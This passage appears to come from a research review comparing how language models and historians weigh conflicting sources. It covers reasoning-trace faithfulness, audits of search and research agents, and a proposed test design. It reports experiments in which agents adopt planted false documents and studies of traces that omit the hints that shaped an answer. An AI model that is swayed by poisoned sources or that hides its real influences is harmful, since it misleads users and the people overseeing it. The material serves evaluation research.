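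The probe for valid and impossible statistics scored only 0.52 and 0.56 when the models read the analyst's claim with the other sources, compared with 0.87 and 0.88 when they read it alone. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models represent the validity of numbers when they read a claim alone, but that this signal disappears when they combine sources.

The scores for single claims overstate how well the probes worked, because the researchers counted a probe as successful even if it was consistently wrong. A probe built on disease claims misclassified every claim about customers and received a perfect score. It had detected a consistent difference between the two versions, but not a general sign that a number was impossible.

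The information doesn't disappear completely among other sources, either. In OLMo, a probe built and tested on the customer conversations separated valid from impossible intervals almost perfectly, with a score of 0.995. But the researchers couldn't find a signal that worked across topics. The probe might also have been detecting the extra decimal places in the impossible interval, in which case its score would be weak evidence that the model recognized the problem.

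*Causal tracing* tests whether a model uses particular words. The researchers first recorded the model's normal answer, then scrambled the activations for the analyst's description with random noise and recorded how the answer changed. Next, they restored the original activations in one layer at a time and measured how much of the normal answer returned:

*Recovery = (restored answer − scrambled answer) ÷ (normal answer − scrambled answer)*

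The researchers looked only at the first digit of the estimate. Suppose that digit averages 7 normally and 5 when the description is scrambled. If restoring one layer's activations raises the average to 6.6, the recovery is (6.6 − 5) ÷ (7 − 5), or 0.8, so that layer's activations carry much of the description's effect.

In Qwen, the pattern of recovery was nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics. The analyst's description had a large effect when no other source agreed with the analyst, and almost none when most did. Pradhan and Goley describe this as agreement turning down the description's influence. A simpler explanation is that a description matters less when other sources already support the same answer.

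For this test, the researchers made Qwen answer immediately, without writing a trace, which may have kept it from checking the numbers. But when they compared four models with reasoning turned on and off, reasoning made none of them better at distinguishing valid from impossible statistics.

### Can a trace be read like a historian's spoken thoughts?

Researchers also had to establish that people's spoken thoughts were worth studying. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report what they are paying attention to at the moment. Reports become unreliable when people describe things they never attended to, such as the causes of their own behavior, because they must infer the answer.

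*How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) also distinguishes thinking aloud from explaining. Someone who thinks aloud while multiplying 24 by 36 produces fragments such as "carry the 2". Explaining the work to a listener requires more orderly thoughts, which can change how the person solves the problem. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* describes an analysis of 94 studies that supports this distinction. On average, simply voicing thoughts didn't affect performance, but having to explain them improved it.

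This is why it matters that Wineburg asked the historians to report their thoughts and not to explain them. But even with good instructions, talking can still have an effect. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, compared 24 students' performance on four tasks in silence and while thinking aloud. Talking raised the students' accuracy by 20 percentage points when they chose between gambles and lowered it by 14 when they added large numbers mentally. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should check the method on each task instead of relying on theory.

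Spoken thoughts can still contain information that behavior alone doesn't. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) found that adding think-aloud transcripts to records of people's choices produced models that predicted those choices better.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a reasoning trace at least analogous to thinking out loud. But a language model may need the written steps to reach its answer, while a historian can usually read a document just as well in silence. Many traces also read more like explanations than like the fragments Ericsson and Simon described.

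Several studies have tested whether traces mention what influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave twelve open-weight models questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which they followed the hint. In 11.8% of these, neither the trace nor the answer mentioned the hint. In more than half, the answer didn't mention it, so the hint often appeared only in the trace. Models acknowledged hints from a professor in both the trace and the answer 58.8% of the time, the highest rate for any type of hint.

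A trace can leave out a hint and still reflect a model's reasoning, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues. Similarly, a historian's spoken thoughts can be informative even if they leave out one influence. The paper also warns that a trace may mention a hint that had no influence.

A more serious problem is that much of the reasoning in some traces comes after the model has effectively settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer while it was still writing its trace. On fairly easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could often identify the answer near the start, well before another model could tell from the text. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found the same kind of mismatch in nine open-weight models.

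Boppana and colleagues found that, on harder science questions, the answer became clear in DeepSeek-R1's activations and in its trace at about the same rate. Signs of reconsideration, such as backtracking, appeared almost exclusively in traces where the probes detected large changes in the expected answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to perform well. These findings are another reason to compare models with historians on documents less famous than those about Lexington.

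A model's reasoning trace can affect its answer even when the trace is wrong. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested how two Qwen3 models used their traces on questions that required combining several passages. The last line of the trace was almost as useful as the whole trace, and a wrong conclusion there often overrode the evidence. This might help explain why Sonnet's doubt about the interval had so little effect, since the doubt came partway through the trace and the decision to trust the analyst came at the end.

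Asking a model afterwards what influenced it is probably a poor substitute for reading its trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models don't acknowledge how their traces affected their answers. In the label experiments, models' stated preferences between sources didn't always match the ones they acted on. People have similar trouble explaining their own behavior.

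*Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) compares traces with outside criteria instead of taking them at face value, as researchers do with students' comments during a test. Wineburg could use the historians' rankings of the documents as such a check, and the Source Preference Index can serve as one for models.

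## Audits and tests of search assistants and research agents

A search assistant chooses its own documents, so it can look up an author, find an original text, or search for an opposing account. A research agent, which runs many searches and writes a report with citations, has more chances to check its sources.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted agents' mistakes into types in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*. Some agents relied on the short extracts in search results without opening the pages, and some answered before they had enough evidence. Others overlooked contradictions or relied too heavily on the sources they found first.

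Assistants also differ in when and where they search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared four major platforms, using real conversations and controlled tests. Some searched much more often than others, and searching didn't always improve the answer. Each platform strongly favored particular websites, so two assistants could disagree simply because they had retrieved different documents.

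### Six checks on an answer

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposed six checks for answers with citations. A judging model receives the question, the documents the assistant retrieved, and the answer. It applies the checks in order and stops at the first one the answer fails.

Suppose an assistant retrieves Barker's diary, Lister's narrative and Mulliken's deposition, then writes that the militia probably fired first at Lexington. It cites Barker and Lister, but adds that Mulliken and 33 other militiamen swore that the British fired first. The reason it gives for favoring Barker's account is that he wrote on the same day and admitted that his own men had charged without orders.

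| Check | What the answer must do | How the Lexington answer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | Cite a real, relevant document for its main claim | Passes by citing Barker |
| 2. Several sources | Cite at least two documents that support the claim | Passes by citing Barker and Lister |
| 3. Independence | Cite support from at least two evidence roots | Passes because each officer wrote his own account |
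| 4. Conflict | Acknowledge any serious contradiction among the documents | Passes by mentioning the deposition |
| 5. Attribution | Say which source supports which side | Passes by naming the witnesses |
| 6. Weighing | Give a good reason for preferring a source, or explain why the evidence is insufficient | Passes by explaining the preference for Barker |

If the documents agree, the fifth check is instead whether the answer preserves their qualifications, and there is no sixth check. An answer's score is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. If the assistant had cited two websites that both reprint Lister, it would have scored 3, though readers would still have seen two citations.

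The Lexington example also shows where the checks are too simple. Lister's account may draw partly on Major Pitcairn's, but the third check only allows it to be classed as independent or not. The sixth check's instructions rank official documents highest and personal blogs lowest, so a judge that applied them strictly might prefer the *London Gazette* to Barker's diary, unlike Wineburg's historians.

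The second check can be too strict. A historian may need only one entry in a birth register to establish a date of birth, but an answer that cites only the register would score 2.

### Correct answers with weak support

Zhao and colleagues applied the checks to 256 answers from Yuanbao, the search assistant of the Chinese company Tencent. All had already passed a test of correctness.

| Result | Answers | Share |
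|---|---|---|
| No valid citation | 23 | 9.0% |
| Only one supporting source | 4 | 1.6% |
| Several pages with one evidence root | 85 | 33.2% |
| Conflict not mentioned | 32 | 12.5% |
| Conflict poorly attributed | 16 | 6.3% |
| Agreeing sources poorly summarized | 9 | 3.5% |
| Sources poorly weighed | 2 | 0.8% |
| Passed every check | 85 | 33.2% |

False corroboration was the most common fault, appearing in as many answers as passed every check. A test that looked only for correct answers with citations would have missed this fault.

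The table understates how often Yuanbao mishandled conflicts, because the judge never looked for a conflict in the 112 answers that failed one of the first three checks. Of the other 144 answers, 54 had conflicting documents. Yuanbao didn't mention the conflict in 32 of those 54, and only five passed every check.

An audit like this can show how often a failure occurs in practice, which controlled experiments can't. Metales and colleagues showed that copied reports can sway a model, but they chose how many copies to give it. In the audit, the copies came from Yuanbao's own searches.

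The rate may not apply elsewhere because the questions were mainly in Chinese and came from one service. Zhao and colleagues warn against extending the result to other services without repeating the audit. They took the answers from logs of reinforcement-learning runs, so users may not have received exactly these answers.

The audit also doesn't show whether the search tool or the model was at fault. If the search returned only copies of one press release, the model couldn't have cited two independent sources. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that no honest answer can score above 3 in such a case. Blaming the model would require evidence that the search returned an independent report, or that the model could have found one by searching again.

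Three open-weight models also wrote answers from the documents Yuanbao had retrieved. Between 52% and 84% of their answers failed one of the first three checks, compared with 44% of Yuanbao's. This comparison favors Yuanbao, because the researchers had removed its incorrect answers but not the other models'.

### Training a model on the checks

Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B as a *reward model*, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Training raised the share of answers it scored correctly from 38% to 84%, in a test of 1,160 answers that covered every way of passing or failing the checks.

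They used this reward model to train a second model, Qwen3-8B, to write better-supported answers from documents that a search had already returned. The reward depended only on the six checks:

*Reward = (score − 1) ÷ 6*

An answer with false corroboration scored 3, so it earned a reward of (3 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.33. An answer that passed every check earned 1. The model got no extra reward for being correct.

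Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers Qwen3-8B gave to 512 questions before and after training. The average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers that passed every check rose from 4.9% to 9.8%.

Much of the improvement came from learning to cite. The number of answers with no valid citation fell from 186 before training to 20 afterwards. The number that failed because of false corroboration rose from 123 to 172 because many more answers reached the third check, but the failure rate among those that reached it fell from 43% to 35%. Among answers that reached the fourth check, the share that missed a conflict fell from 39% to 35%.

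Training therefore seems to have improved the model's handling of copies and conflicts much less than the average score suggests. The answers that reached these checks only after training may have involved harder questions, which would hide some of the improvement. The model also couldn't search during training, so it couldn't learn to look for an independent source.

### One false page against the records

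*DRNoise* (2026) tested agents that could keep searching. Its 100 tasks required them to work out an answer from several records. In one task, agents had to find the supplier that had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The answer was Brindle Components, but no document stated this directly, so agents had to match supplier codes to names, check the certificates, and compare scheduled arrival times with actual ones. A second set of records led to the same answer.

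The researchers then added one false page, a trade publication's review that named Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions, and left the true records available. GPT-5.4, running in an agent framework called MiroFlow, solved 70% of the tasks without the false pages and 22% with them. The table shows results for four models in a simpler framework.

| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with the false page |
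|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

These models switched to the false page's answer on 73% to 98% of the tasks they had solved without it.

GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every run. But when the false page was present, it averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and found a complete set of records on 16 tasks instead of 45. The false page seems to have made it stop searching early.

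Stopping early doesn't explain every failure. On another supplier task, GPT-5.4 found records showing that a shipment from Rook Machining was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. Its last search returned the late delivery again, but the model still named Rook as the supplier that had delivered everything on time.

When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records at once along with the false page, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. It could usually weigh the records against the page once it had them, so its main difficulty was probably gathering enough of them before answering.

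Historians would recognize that the trade review was written after the events it described, while the delivery records were made as they happened. But the agents often trusted the review over the records, much as Darrel trusted the textbook over the eyewitnesses at Lexington.

But a historian also needs enough records before rejecting a later account. An agent that has found only a list of supplier codes has no evidence against the review, and might reasonably report the review's claim with a warning. The tasks required one exact answer, so agents had little opportunity to add such a warning.

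The type of page made some difference. When the false answer appeared in a trade review, GPT-5.4 adopted it on 84% of the tasks it had previously solved. The rate was 83% for an official audit report and 54% for an anonymous forum post. Trusting an audit report is fairly reasonable, since auditors normally inspect records, but trusting an anonymous forum post is harder to defend.

Instructions also helped. A general request to verify the answer against the evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Warning it about summaries and telling it to rely on the records when they conflicted with a summary raised the score to 67. Historians follow much the same rule, and GPT-5.4 could often follow it when told to.

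### False conclusions in longer reports

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write long reports. They used a language model to create 5,933 documents supporting false conclusions on 100 research tasks. They added some of these to the search results of two open-source agent frameworks, each run with three models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it just mentioned or refuted it.

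None of the reports endorsed a false conclusion without the false documents, but an average of 54.7% did when one was added. Adding more made little difference, as the average peaked at 61.0% with three documents and was 58.3% with five. In the label experiments, by contrast, repeating a claim could reverse a model's preference. Perhaps one document was enough on most of the tasks where an agent could be persuaded at all.

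Timing mattered much more. Agents endorsed the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they received the documents before starting their research, 44.2% when they received them during it, and 85.5% when they received them just before writing the report. Agents that received the documents earlier had more time to find better evidence.

Documents also succeeded more often when they were written like research papers (61.0%) than like social media posts (37.5%). Attributing a paper to a low-authority institution instead of a high-authority one reduced its success rate from 61.0% to 46.2%.

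Google's Gemini Deep Research was more sensitive to authority. It adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the documents came from high-authority institutions and in 8% when they came from low-authority ones. But it received the documents through a feature for local sources, which may have led it to treat them differently from ordinary web pages.

The models could recognize these falsehoods when checking was their only task. Five models with search tools had classified every document as misleading, and three of them also ran the open-source agents. The perfect record is partly due to selection, because Zhu and colleagues kept only the documents that all five had rejected. The contrast still resembles Pradhan and Goley's result with flawed statistics.

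Having a second agent check and revise each finished report claim by claim helped some models more than others. In one framework, it reduced the share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion from 60–76% to 20–58%. The second agent searched the same collection of documents, so it could find the false ones again and treat them as accurate.

### Evidence that agents find early or often

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, tracked the searches of six research agents, including those from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. They chose 100 tasks likely to cause errors and called the set DeepHalluBench.

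The agents used far fewer of the passages they retrieved late in their research, even when those passages were more relevant. Zhan and colleagues call this an "anchor effect". It can be harmless if the early passages already answer the question. On a disputed event, though, an agent could adopt Lister's account and then make little use of Barker's diary when it retrieves the diary later.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that false documents had the most influence just before the writing stage. Zhu and colleagues chose when to introduce those documents, while an ordinary late discovery competes with everything the agent has already gathered.

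Zhan and colleagues also grouped passages with similar content and compared small groups with large ones of about the same relevance. The agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones, and all six ignored small groups at a higher rate. The researchers conclude that agents prefer evidence they see repeatedly.

The counting method alone could produce much of this difference. A group counted as used if the agent used any passage in it, so a larger group had more chances to count. Suppose an agent used each passage with a probability of 4%, regardless of group size. It would ignore a group of four passages 85% of the time (0.96⁴) and a group of seven 75% of the time (0.96⁷), even if it had no preference for repetition. A large group might also contain independent reports, which would deserve extra weight.

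The same study found that between 7% and 21% of the agents' claims cited a document that didn't support them, even though the agent had retrieved another document that did. A further 10% to 15% had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that tended to cause such errors.

### Audits of news answers

Journalists and fact-checkers have audited assistants on questions about the news. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in 2025, compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news. More recently, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that retrieved evidence supported most of what assistants wrote, but some claims relied on search results the assistants hadn't cited. Readers can't consider who wrote a source if they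 don't know the assistant used it.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation before and after Full Fact published articles about the claims. The later failures are more worrying because a search could by then have led to a correction. But these failures don't show whether a chatbot searched, whether its search tool found the correction, or whether the model received the correction and failed to use it.

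The title of another report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, suggests that an assistant's answers may change from one day to the next. If they do, a single test is weak evidence of how the assistant usually behaves. Such audits can also focus on claims that are already causing trouble, so their error rates may not apply to everyday questions.

*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but whose failures of context and judgment could make conspiracy theories seem legitimate. Counting factual errors can miss such failures. The models that gave a false official history equal standing with the factual account failed in a similar way.

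### Do agents read laterally?

There is little direct evidence on whether agents read laterally, partly because researchers use the term in different ways. *ReadProbe* (2023), which presents a language-model tool to help people read laterally, uses the term to mean comparing information from several sources. By that definition, most research agents read laterally all the time. Wineburg and McGrew used it more narrowly, to mean checking who is behind a page. An agent could read thirty articles about bullying, including one from the American College of Pediatricians, without ever looking up that organization.

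In the closest test, Loru and colleagues had agents judge the reliability of news sites and let them search the web. The Gemini agent looked up 23% of the sites, and the GPT agent looked up 20%. Both used small models that are now out of date. A low rate may be reasonable, because someone who already knows a newspaper's reputation has little reason to look it up. How often the agents looked up sites they didn't know would be more informative.

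Newer agents also differ in how they read sources. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two agents each compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses 18 times. The agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra opened official documents and searched within them. The one running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had a tool for opening pages but never used it, and wrote its reports from search results alone.

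An agent that skips a page is reading laterally only if it investigates who published the page. In four runs, the Claude agent did something slightly similar when it looked up credit ratings, which are outsiders' assessments of the companies. But it was researching the companies themselves, so it wasn't deciding whether to trust a page they had published.

The false documents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment offer indirect evidence about whether agents check their sources. The institutions named in the examples appear to be invented, so an agent that looked one up would probably have found no mention of it elsewhere. The agents adopted the false claims at high rates, which suggests that they seldom looked the institutions up, or that finding nothing didn't make them more cautious.

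## How to build a test that compares models with historians

No published study appears to have given historians and language models the same conflicting documents and marked both groups the same way. Gao and colleagues came closest, comparing models with historians on questions about the Chinese imperial examinations. But their sample questions come without documents, so neither group had to choose between two accounts. Trzoss and colleagues used source material, but they compared the models with school pupils.

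Without a direct comparison, nobody knows how large the gap between models and historians is, or whether it exists for every skill. Repeating a table swayed the models that Schuster and colleagues tested, but it might also sway a historian in a hurry. Wineburg recorded how often historians looked at the author first, but he never changed the author's name to see how much it mattered. The experiments on models mostly compare them with an ideal reader, and historians may also fall short of that ideal.

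The test described below is a proposal assembled from published methods, and nobody has yet run it as a whole.

### Short questions about a single source

History educators already have ways to score how people use sources. The Stanford History Education Group developed History Assessments of Thinking (HATs), short written questions about a source that each focus on one skill and need only a brief answer. Breakstone explains in *History Assessments of Thinking* that multiple-choice tests reveal little about students' reasoning, while document-based essays take too long to mark for everyday use.

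One HAT shows a painting by J.L.G. Ferris called *The First Thanksgiving 1621*, with the publication date 1932. Students say whether they agree that it helps historians understand the relationship between the Wampanoag and the Pilgrim settlers in 1621, and briefly explain why. The Digital Inquiry Group, which now publishes the HATs, scores the explanation at three levels. The sample answers in the table are invented.

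| Level | What the explanation does | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | Explains why the gap in time makes the painting weak evidence about 1621 | "It came out 311 years later, so the artist couldn't have seen how the two groups behaved." |
| Emergent | Questions the painting's reliability but doesn't fully explain the gap in time | "The artist may have wanted the settlers to look generous." |
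| Basic | Takes the painting at face value or gives an irrelevant reason | "It shows them sharing a meal, and that's what Thanksgiving is." |

A student who disagrees for a bad reason doesn't reach the top level. In a question about another painting, the Digital Inquiry Group also asks what further information would help to judge the painting's reliability. This helps test whether a reader knows what to look for next.

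It is easier to notice a source's date than to use it to interpret the source. Another HAT shows a poster for a 1936 play about the abolitionist John Brown. Students give the date, then choose facts that might explain why the play's authors wrote it, such as one author's membership of the Communist Party, which protested against lynching. One teacher told Breakstone that many students copy the date without thinking about what was happening at the time. A model can do the same, so a test should give credit only when the date affects its interpretation.

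Breakstone and his colleagues tested the questions on thousands of students and interviewed some of them as they thought aloud. Even carefully reviewed questions rarely worked as expected the first time, though sometimes the fix was as small as adding a date.

Smith, Breakstone and Wineburg (2018), also called *History Assessments of Thinking*, had 26 high-school students think aloud while answering eight HATs and multiple-choice versions of them. Both formats prompted historical thinking, but the written answers reflected the students' ability better, and the multiple-choice versions prompted more irrelevant reasoning. *Assessments of historical thinking* (Smith, 2014) reports the same problem with multiple choice. The two works may describe the same interviews, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

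Ercikan and colleagues (2015), in *New Directions in Assessing Historical Thinking*, made a similar check with 35 Canadian students and a different history test. Students who voiced the relevant kind of thinking usually scored higher, though few of the differences were statistically significant. Every student compared the documents on one question, but that question included an instruction to compare them. Including such an instruction in a test for models would likewise hide whether they compare sources unprompted.

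All this evidence comes from students, and HATs may be too easy to separate one historian from another. An abstract for a 2019 meeting of the American Historical Association describes the use of HATs beyond school, at Augustana College, to assess sourcing by history majors. Comparing historians with strong models would probably require harder questions, with several documents that disagree.

### A scale for longer answers

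In *Exploring Patterns of Historical Thinking through Eighth-Grade Students' Argumentative Writing*, Nokes (2017) developed a scale for such questions. He gave 427 American eighth-graders seven of the Lexington accounts and asked whether a painting of the battle was accurate. The students then had to say which documents were most and least reliable. Nokes sorted their use of sources into five levels.

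| Level | How the student uses sources | Students |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doesn't mention where the documents came from | 41.3% |
| 2 | Mentions a source without judging it | 5.9% |
| 3 | Judges a source by poor historical reasoning | 7.8% |
| 4 | Judges sources fairly well but doesn't use the judgment in the main argument | 39.2% |
| 5 | Uses the judgment to support the main argument | 5.9% |

The fourth level resembles what researchers have seen in reasoning traces. A student called Gayle wrote that the novel wasn't useful because novelists make a story more or less dramatic, but she had already cited the novel as evidence that the British fired first.

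The order of the questions made a large difference. The instructions told students to analyze the documents as a historian would, but of the 1,135 remarks that used a document's source, only 27 appeared in the answers about the painting. The rest came after Nokes asked about reliability. A test that asked only about reliability would have made these students look much more skilled, and it could do the same for models.

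The scale doesn't fully check whether a student has understood the documents. One student, Joey, reached the top level by arguing that the British fired first and citing two sources he trusted, Mulliken's deposition and Barker's diary. But Barker wrote that the militia fired first. A marker should score accuracy separately from the use of sources.

Rubrics can also reward things that models do easily. The top level for sourcing in the UMBC Center for History Education's *Historical Thinking Skills Scoring Rubric* (2013) requires students to cite every author and original date and to judge reliability from the author's perspective and purpose. A model could cite the authors and dates just by copying them from the labels.

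### Writing documents that nobody has read

The original Lexington documents would make a poor test because a model may have learned in training which of them historians prefer and why. Researchers call this problem *contamination*. Cowgill and Waring reprint all the documents, Nokes prints his questions and marking rules along with students' answers, and the Digital Inquiry Group updated its own lesson on the battle in June 2026. The Thanksgiving question has the same problem because its scoring guide is online.

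The new documents should describe an invented event in a real period, so that readers can use what they know about the period but can't remember the answer. Suppose a customs warehouse burns down on the night of 3 March 1766 in Port Ansley, an invented harbor in a British colony in North America.

| Document | Date | Account of the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's dispatch to London | 6 March 1766 | A mob set it |
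| Sworn statement by 22 townspeople, for Parliament | 10 March 1766 | The soldiers on guard caused it |
| Private diary of the lieutenant in charge of the guard | 3 March 1766 | A soldier dropped a lantern before any crowd arrived |
| Log of a Bristol ship in the harbor | 3 March 1766 | Flames were visible while the quay was empty |
| London newspaper report | May 1766 | A mob set it, in words close to the governor's |
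| School textbook | 1958 | Patriots set it as a protest |

Like Barker's diary, the lieutenant's diary admits something embarrassing about the writer's own side. The ship's log supports it from a different viewpoint, so the lantern is the most likely cause. The other accounts come from interested parties or from people who weren't there, so a careful reader who had only those should leave the question open. The test needs one version with the diary and the log and one without them, because a model may have learned from discussions of Lexington that the safe answer is "we can't know".

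Because the setting is real, the test can also check contextualization. Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, an unpopular tax on the colonies, on 18 March 1766. Explaining the governor's dispatch as a reaction to the repeal would be hindsight, because the governor wrote it twelve days earlier.

Historians should write the documents, and specialists in the period should check them. If the ship came from Denmark instead of Bristol, for example, a specialist might suspect a forgery, because British law barred most foreign ships from trading with the colonies. That suspicion would be good sourcing, but it would spoil the comparison. The testers should also tell everyone taking the test, including the models, that the documents are newly written, and ask them to treat the documents as real.

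One set of documents about a warehouse fire isn't enough, since a model might happen to do well or badly on that subject. The testers would need perhaps twenty sets about different events, and would have to keep them off the web and replace them from time to time.

Researchers could also include the original Lexington documents to check for contamination. If a model does much better on Lexington than on the new sets, while historians who know little about the Revolution do equally well on both, the model's advantage on Lexington probably comes from memory.

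### Changing one thing at a time

The test's first comparison keeps the text of the diary and changes its label. The strong label attributes the diary to the lieutenant, writing on the night of the fire, and the weak label attributes it to a merchant in a town 200 miles away, writing in 1790. The text has to suit both authors, so it can't contain "we" or "tonight". This comparison should leave out the ship's log, because the log could settle the matter whoever wrote the diary.

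These two labels differ in date, in what the author could have seen and in motive. Further versions should change only one of these at a time. A test of motive, for instance, could attribute the same eyewitness account to either the lieutenant or a townsman whom the governor had accused of arson. Both were there, but only the townsman gains by blaming a soldier. A last version changes only the lieutenant's surname, which shouldn't affect anyone's answer.

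The second comparison adds support for the governor's dispatch. Some readers get only the dispatch and the diary. Others also get the newspaper report, with a note saying either that the paper took the story from the dispatch or that its own correspondent watched from the quay. The two versions of the report are otherwise identical, so any difference in readers' answers between them must come from the note.

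A note makes the task easier than real research. Metales and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, which supplied the provenance, don't show whether a model can identify independent reporting. A harder version would replace the note with a clue. If the dispatch and the newspaper misspell the warehouse keeper's name the same way, one probably copied the other. Editors of old manuscripts use such shared mistakes to work out which copies are related. In the matching independent version, the newspaper would spell the name correctly and give a detail that the dispatch lacks.

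The third comparison changes the question from "What caused the fire?" to "What did the governor want London to believe?" The most useful document then changes from the diary to the dispatch, even if the dispatch is unreliable about the fire. A reader who only ranked the documents by trustworthiness would choose the diary both times. However, a model could find the dispatch by matching the word "governor", so some versions should ask what impression officials hoped to give their superiors, and the explanation should cover what the dispatch leaves out.

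Readers should first answer the main question by choosing the townspeople, the soldiers or "the documents don't settle it". They should then explain their choice in up to 150 words before answering questions about each document's reliability and what evidence they would look for next. Nokes suggests that his students might have used sources more if he had asked about reliability first, and a similar change helped models with news sites. A second group of historians and a second set of model runs could therefore start with the reliability questions. The order of the documents should also vary.

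### Measuring the changes

Schuster and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to each answer. Historians don't produce such probabilities, so this test counts choices. Its main measure is the *source effect*:

*Source effect = share choosing the diary's answer under the strong label − share choosing it under the weak label*

Suppose a model blames the soldiers in 80 of 100 trials with the strong label and 55 of 100 with the weak one. The source effect is 0.80 − 0.55, or 0.25. The margin of error for 95% confidence is:

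*1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100) = 0.125*

The true effect is therefore probably between about 0.125 and 0.375. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated runs on the same documents are not. Suppose each label instead had twenty document sets of its own, with five runs on each, and answers about the same set had a correlation of 0.5. The 100 runs would be equivalent to 100 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33, independent trials, and the margin would grow to about 0.22.

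The table defines the other measures, with invented results for the same model.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copy effect | Share blaming the townspeople with a copied report − share without it | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
| Independence effect | Share blaming the townspeople with an independent report − share with a copied one | 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05 |
| Question effect | Share choosing the dispatch as most useful for the question about London − share choosing it for the question about the fire | 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 |
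| Doubt effect | Share saying "not settled" without the diary and log − share saying it with them | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Follow-through | Answers that reject a document's claim after finding a serious flaw ÷ all answers that find the flaw | 20 ÷ 50 = 0.40 |

This invented model switches to suitable documents when the question changes, but it gives a copied newspaper report almost as much weight as a second witness. A single total score would hide that difference.

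A large source effect can reflect poor judgment, since a reader who believed anything an officer wrote would have a very large one. So before the test, a separate group of historians should write down which changes ought to matter and in which direction. The historians who take the test then show how much those changes affect expert readers in practice.

### Choosing the people

Historians of the period and historians from other fields should both take part, because the Lincoln study found that they read differently. A model knows something about almost every period, so neither group matches it perfectly. Lawyers would be a useful third group because they also read conflicting testimony, and comparing them with historians would help show how much of the skill comes from historical training. History majors could show how much a few years of study help. If the test allowed searching, it would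 also need fact-checkers.

Unlike a model, a historian can't forget a document and read it again with a different label, so each historian should see each set only once. Twenty historians reading ten sets each, half with strong labels and half with weak ones, would give 100 answers for each type of label. At half an hour per set, each historian would need five hours. Models could run every version of the test, but the historians would probably have time only for the most important comparisons.

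Suppose the historians blame the soldiers 90% of the time with the strong label and 45% with the weak one. Their source effect is 0.45, 0.20 more than the model's. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.17, even if every answer is independent. A study with only eight historians, like Wineburg's, could easily miss a gap of this size unless each historian read many sets.

Both groups should get the same instructions, with the labels in the same place. The historians could think aloud in a separate session, since talking can change how people perform. Neither their comments nor the models' reasoning traces should count towards the main score, because the two aren't equivalent.

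### Marking without knowing who wrote the answer

Markers may score an answer more harshly or more generously if they know a model wrote it. They should therefore see only the final text, with all answers in the same format and spelling mistakes corrected for both models and historians. Style may still reveal which answers came from models, so after scoring each answer, markers should guess whether a model or a historian wrote it. If they usually guess correctly, the marking wasn't really blind.

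Fluent writing could also earn undeserved marks, as it may have in the Polish essays. Breakstone's group used sentence starters to separate students' historical thinking from their writing ability. A starter for this test might be "On this question, I trust document ___ more than document ___ because ___".

The conclusion and the reason need separate scores. An answer that correctly blames the lantern "because the diary has the most detail" should get credit for the conclusion but little for the reason. Distrusting the diary because an officer may have wanted to protect his men shows some awareness of motive, but misses the fact that the diary blames one of them. A marker could adapt Nokes's five levels to score the reasons, and separately score whether each statement about the documents is accurate.

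Markers also need to know what good reasoning about sources looks like. Breakstone interviewed eighteen teachers and found that those with training and practice in teaching with documents were better at interpreting students' answers. Knowledge of history alone seemed to help much less, so a professor who knows the 1760s well might still need practice with the marking scheme.

Two people should mark every answer independently. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

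*Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

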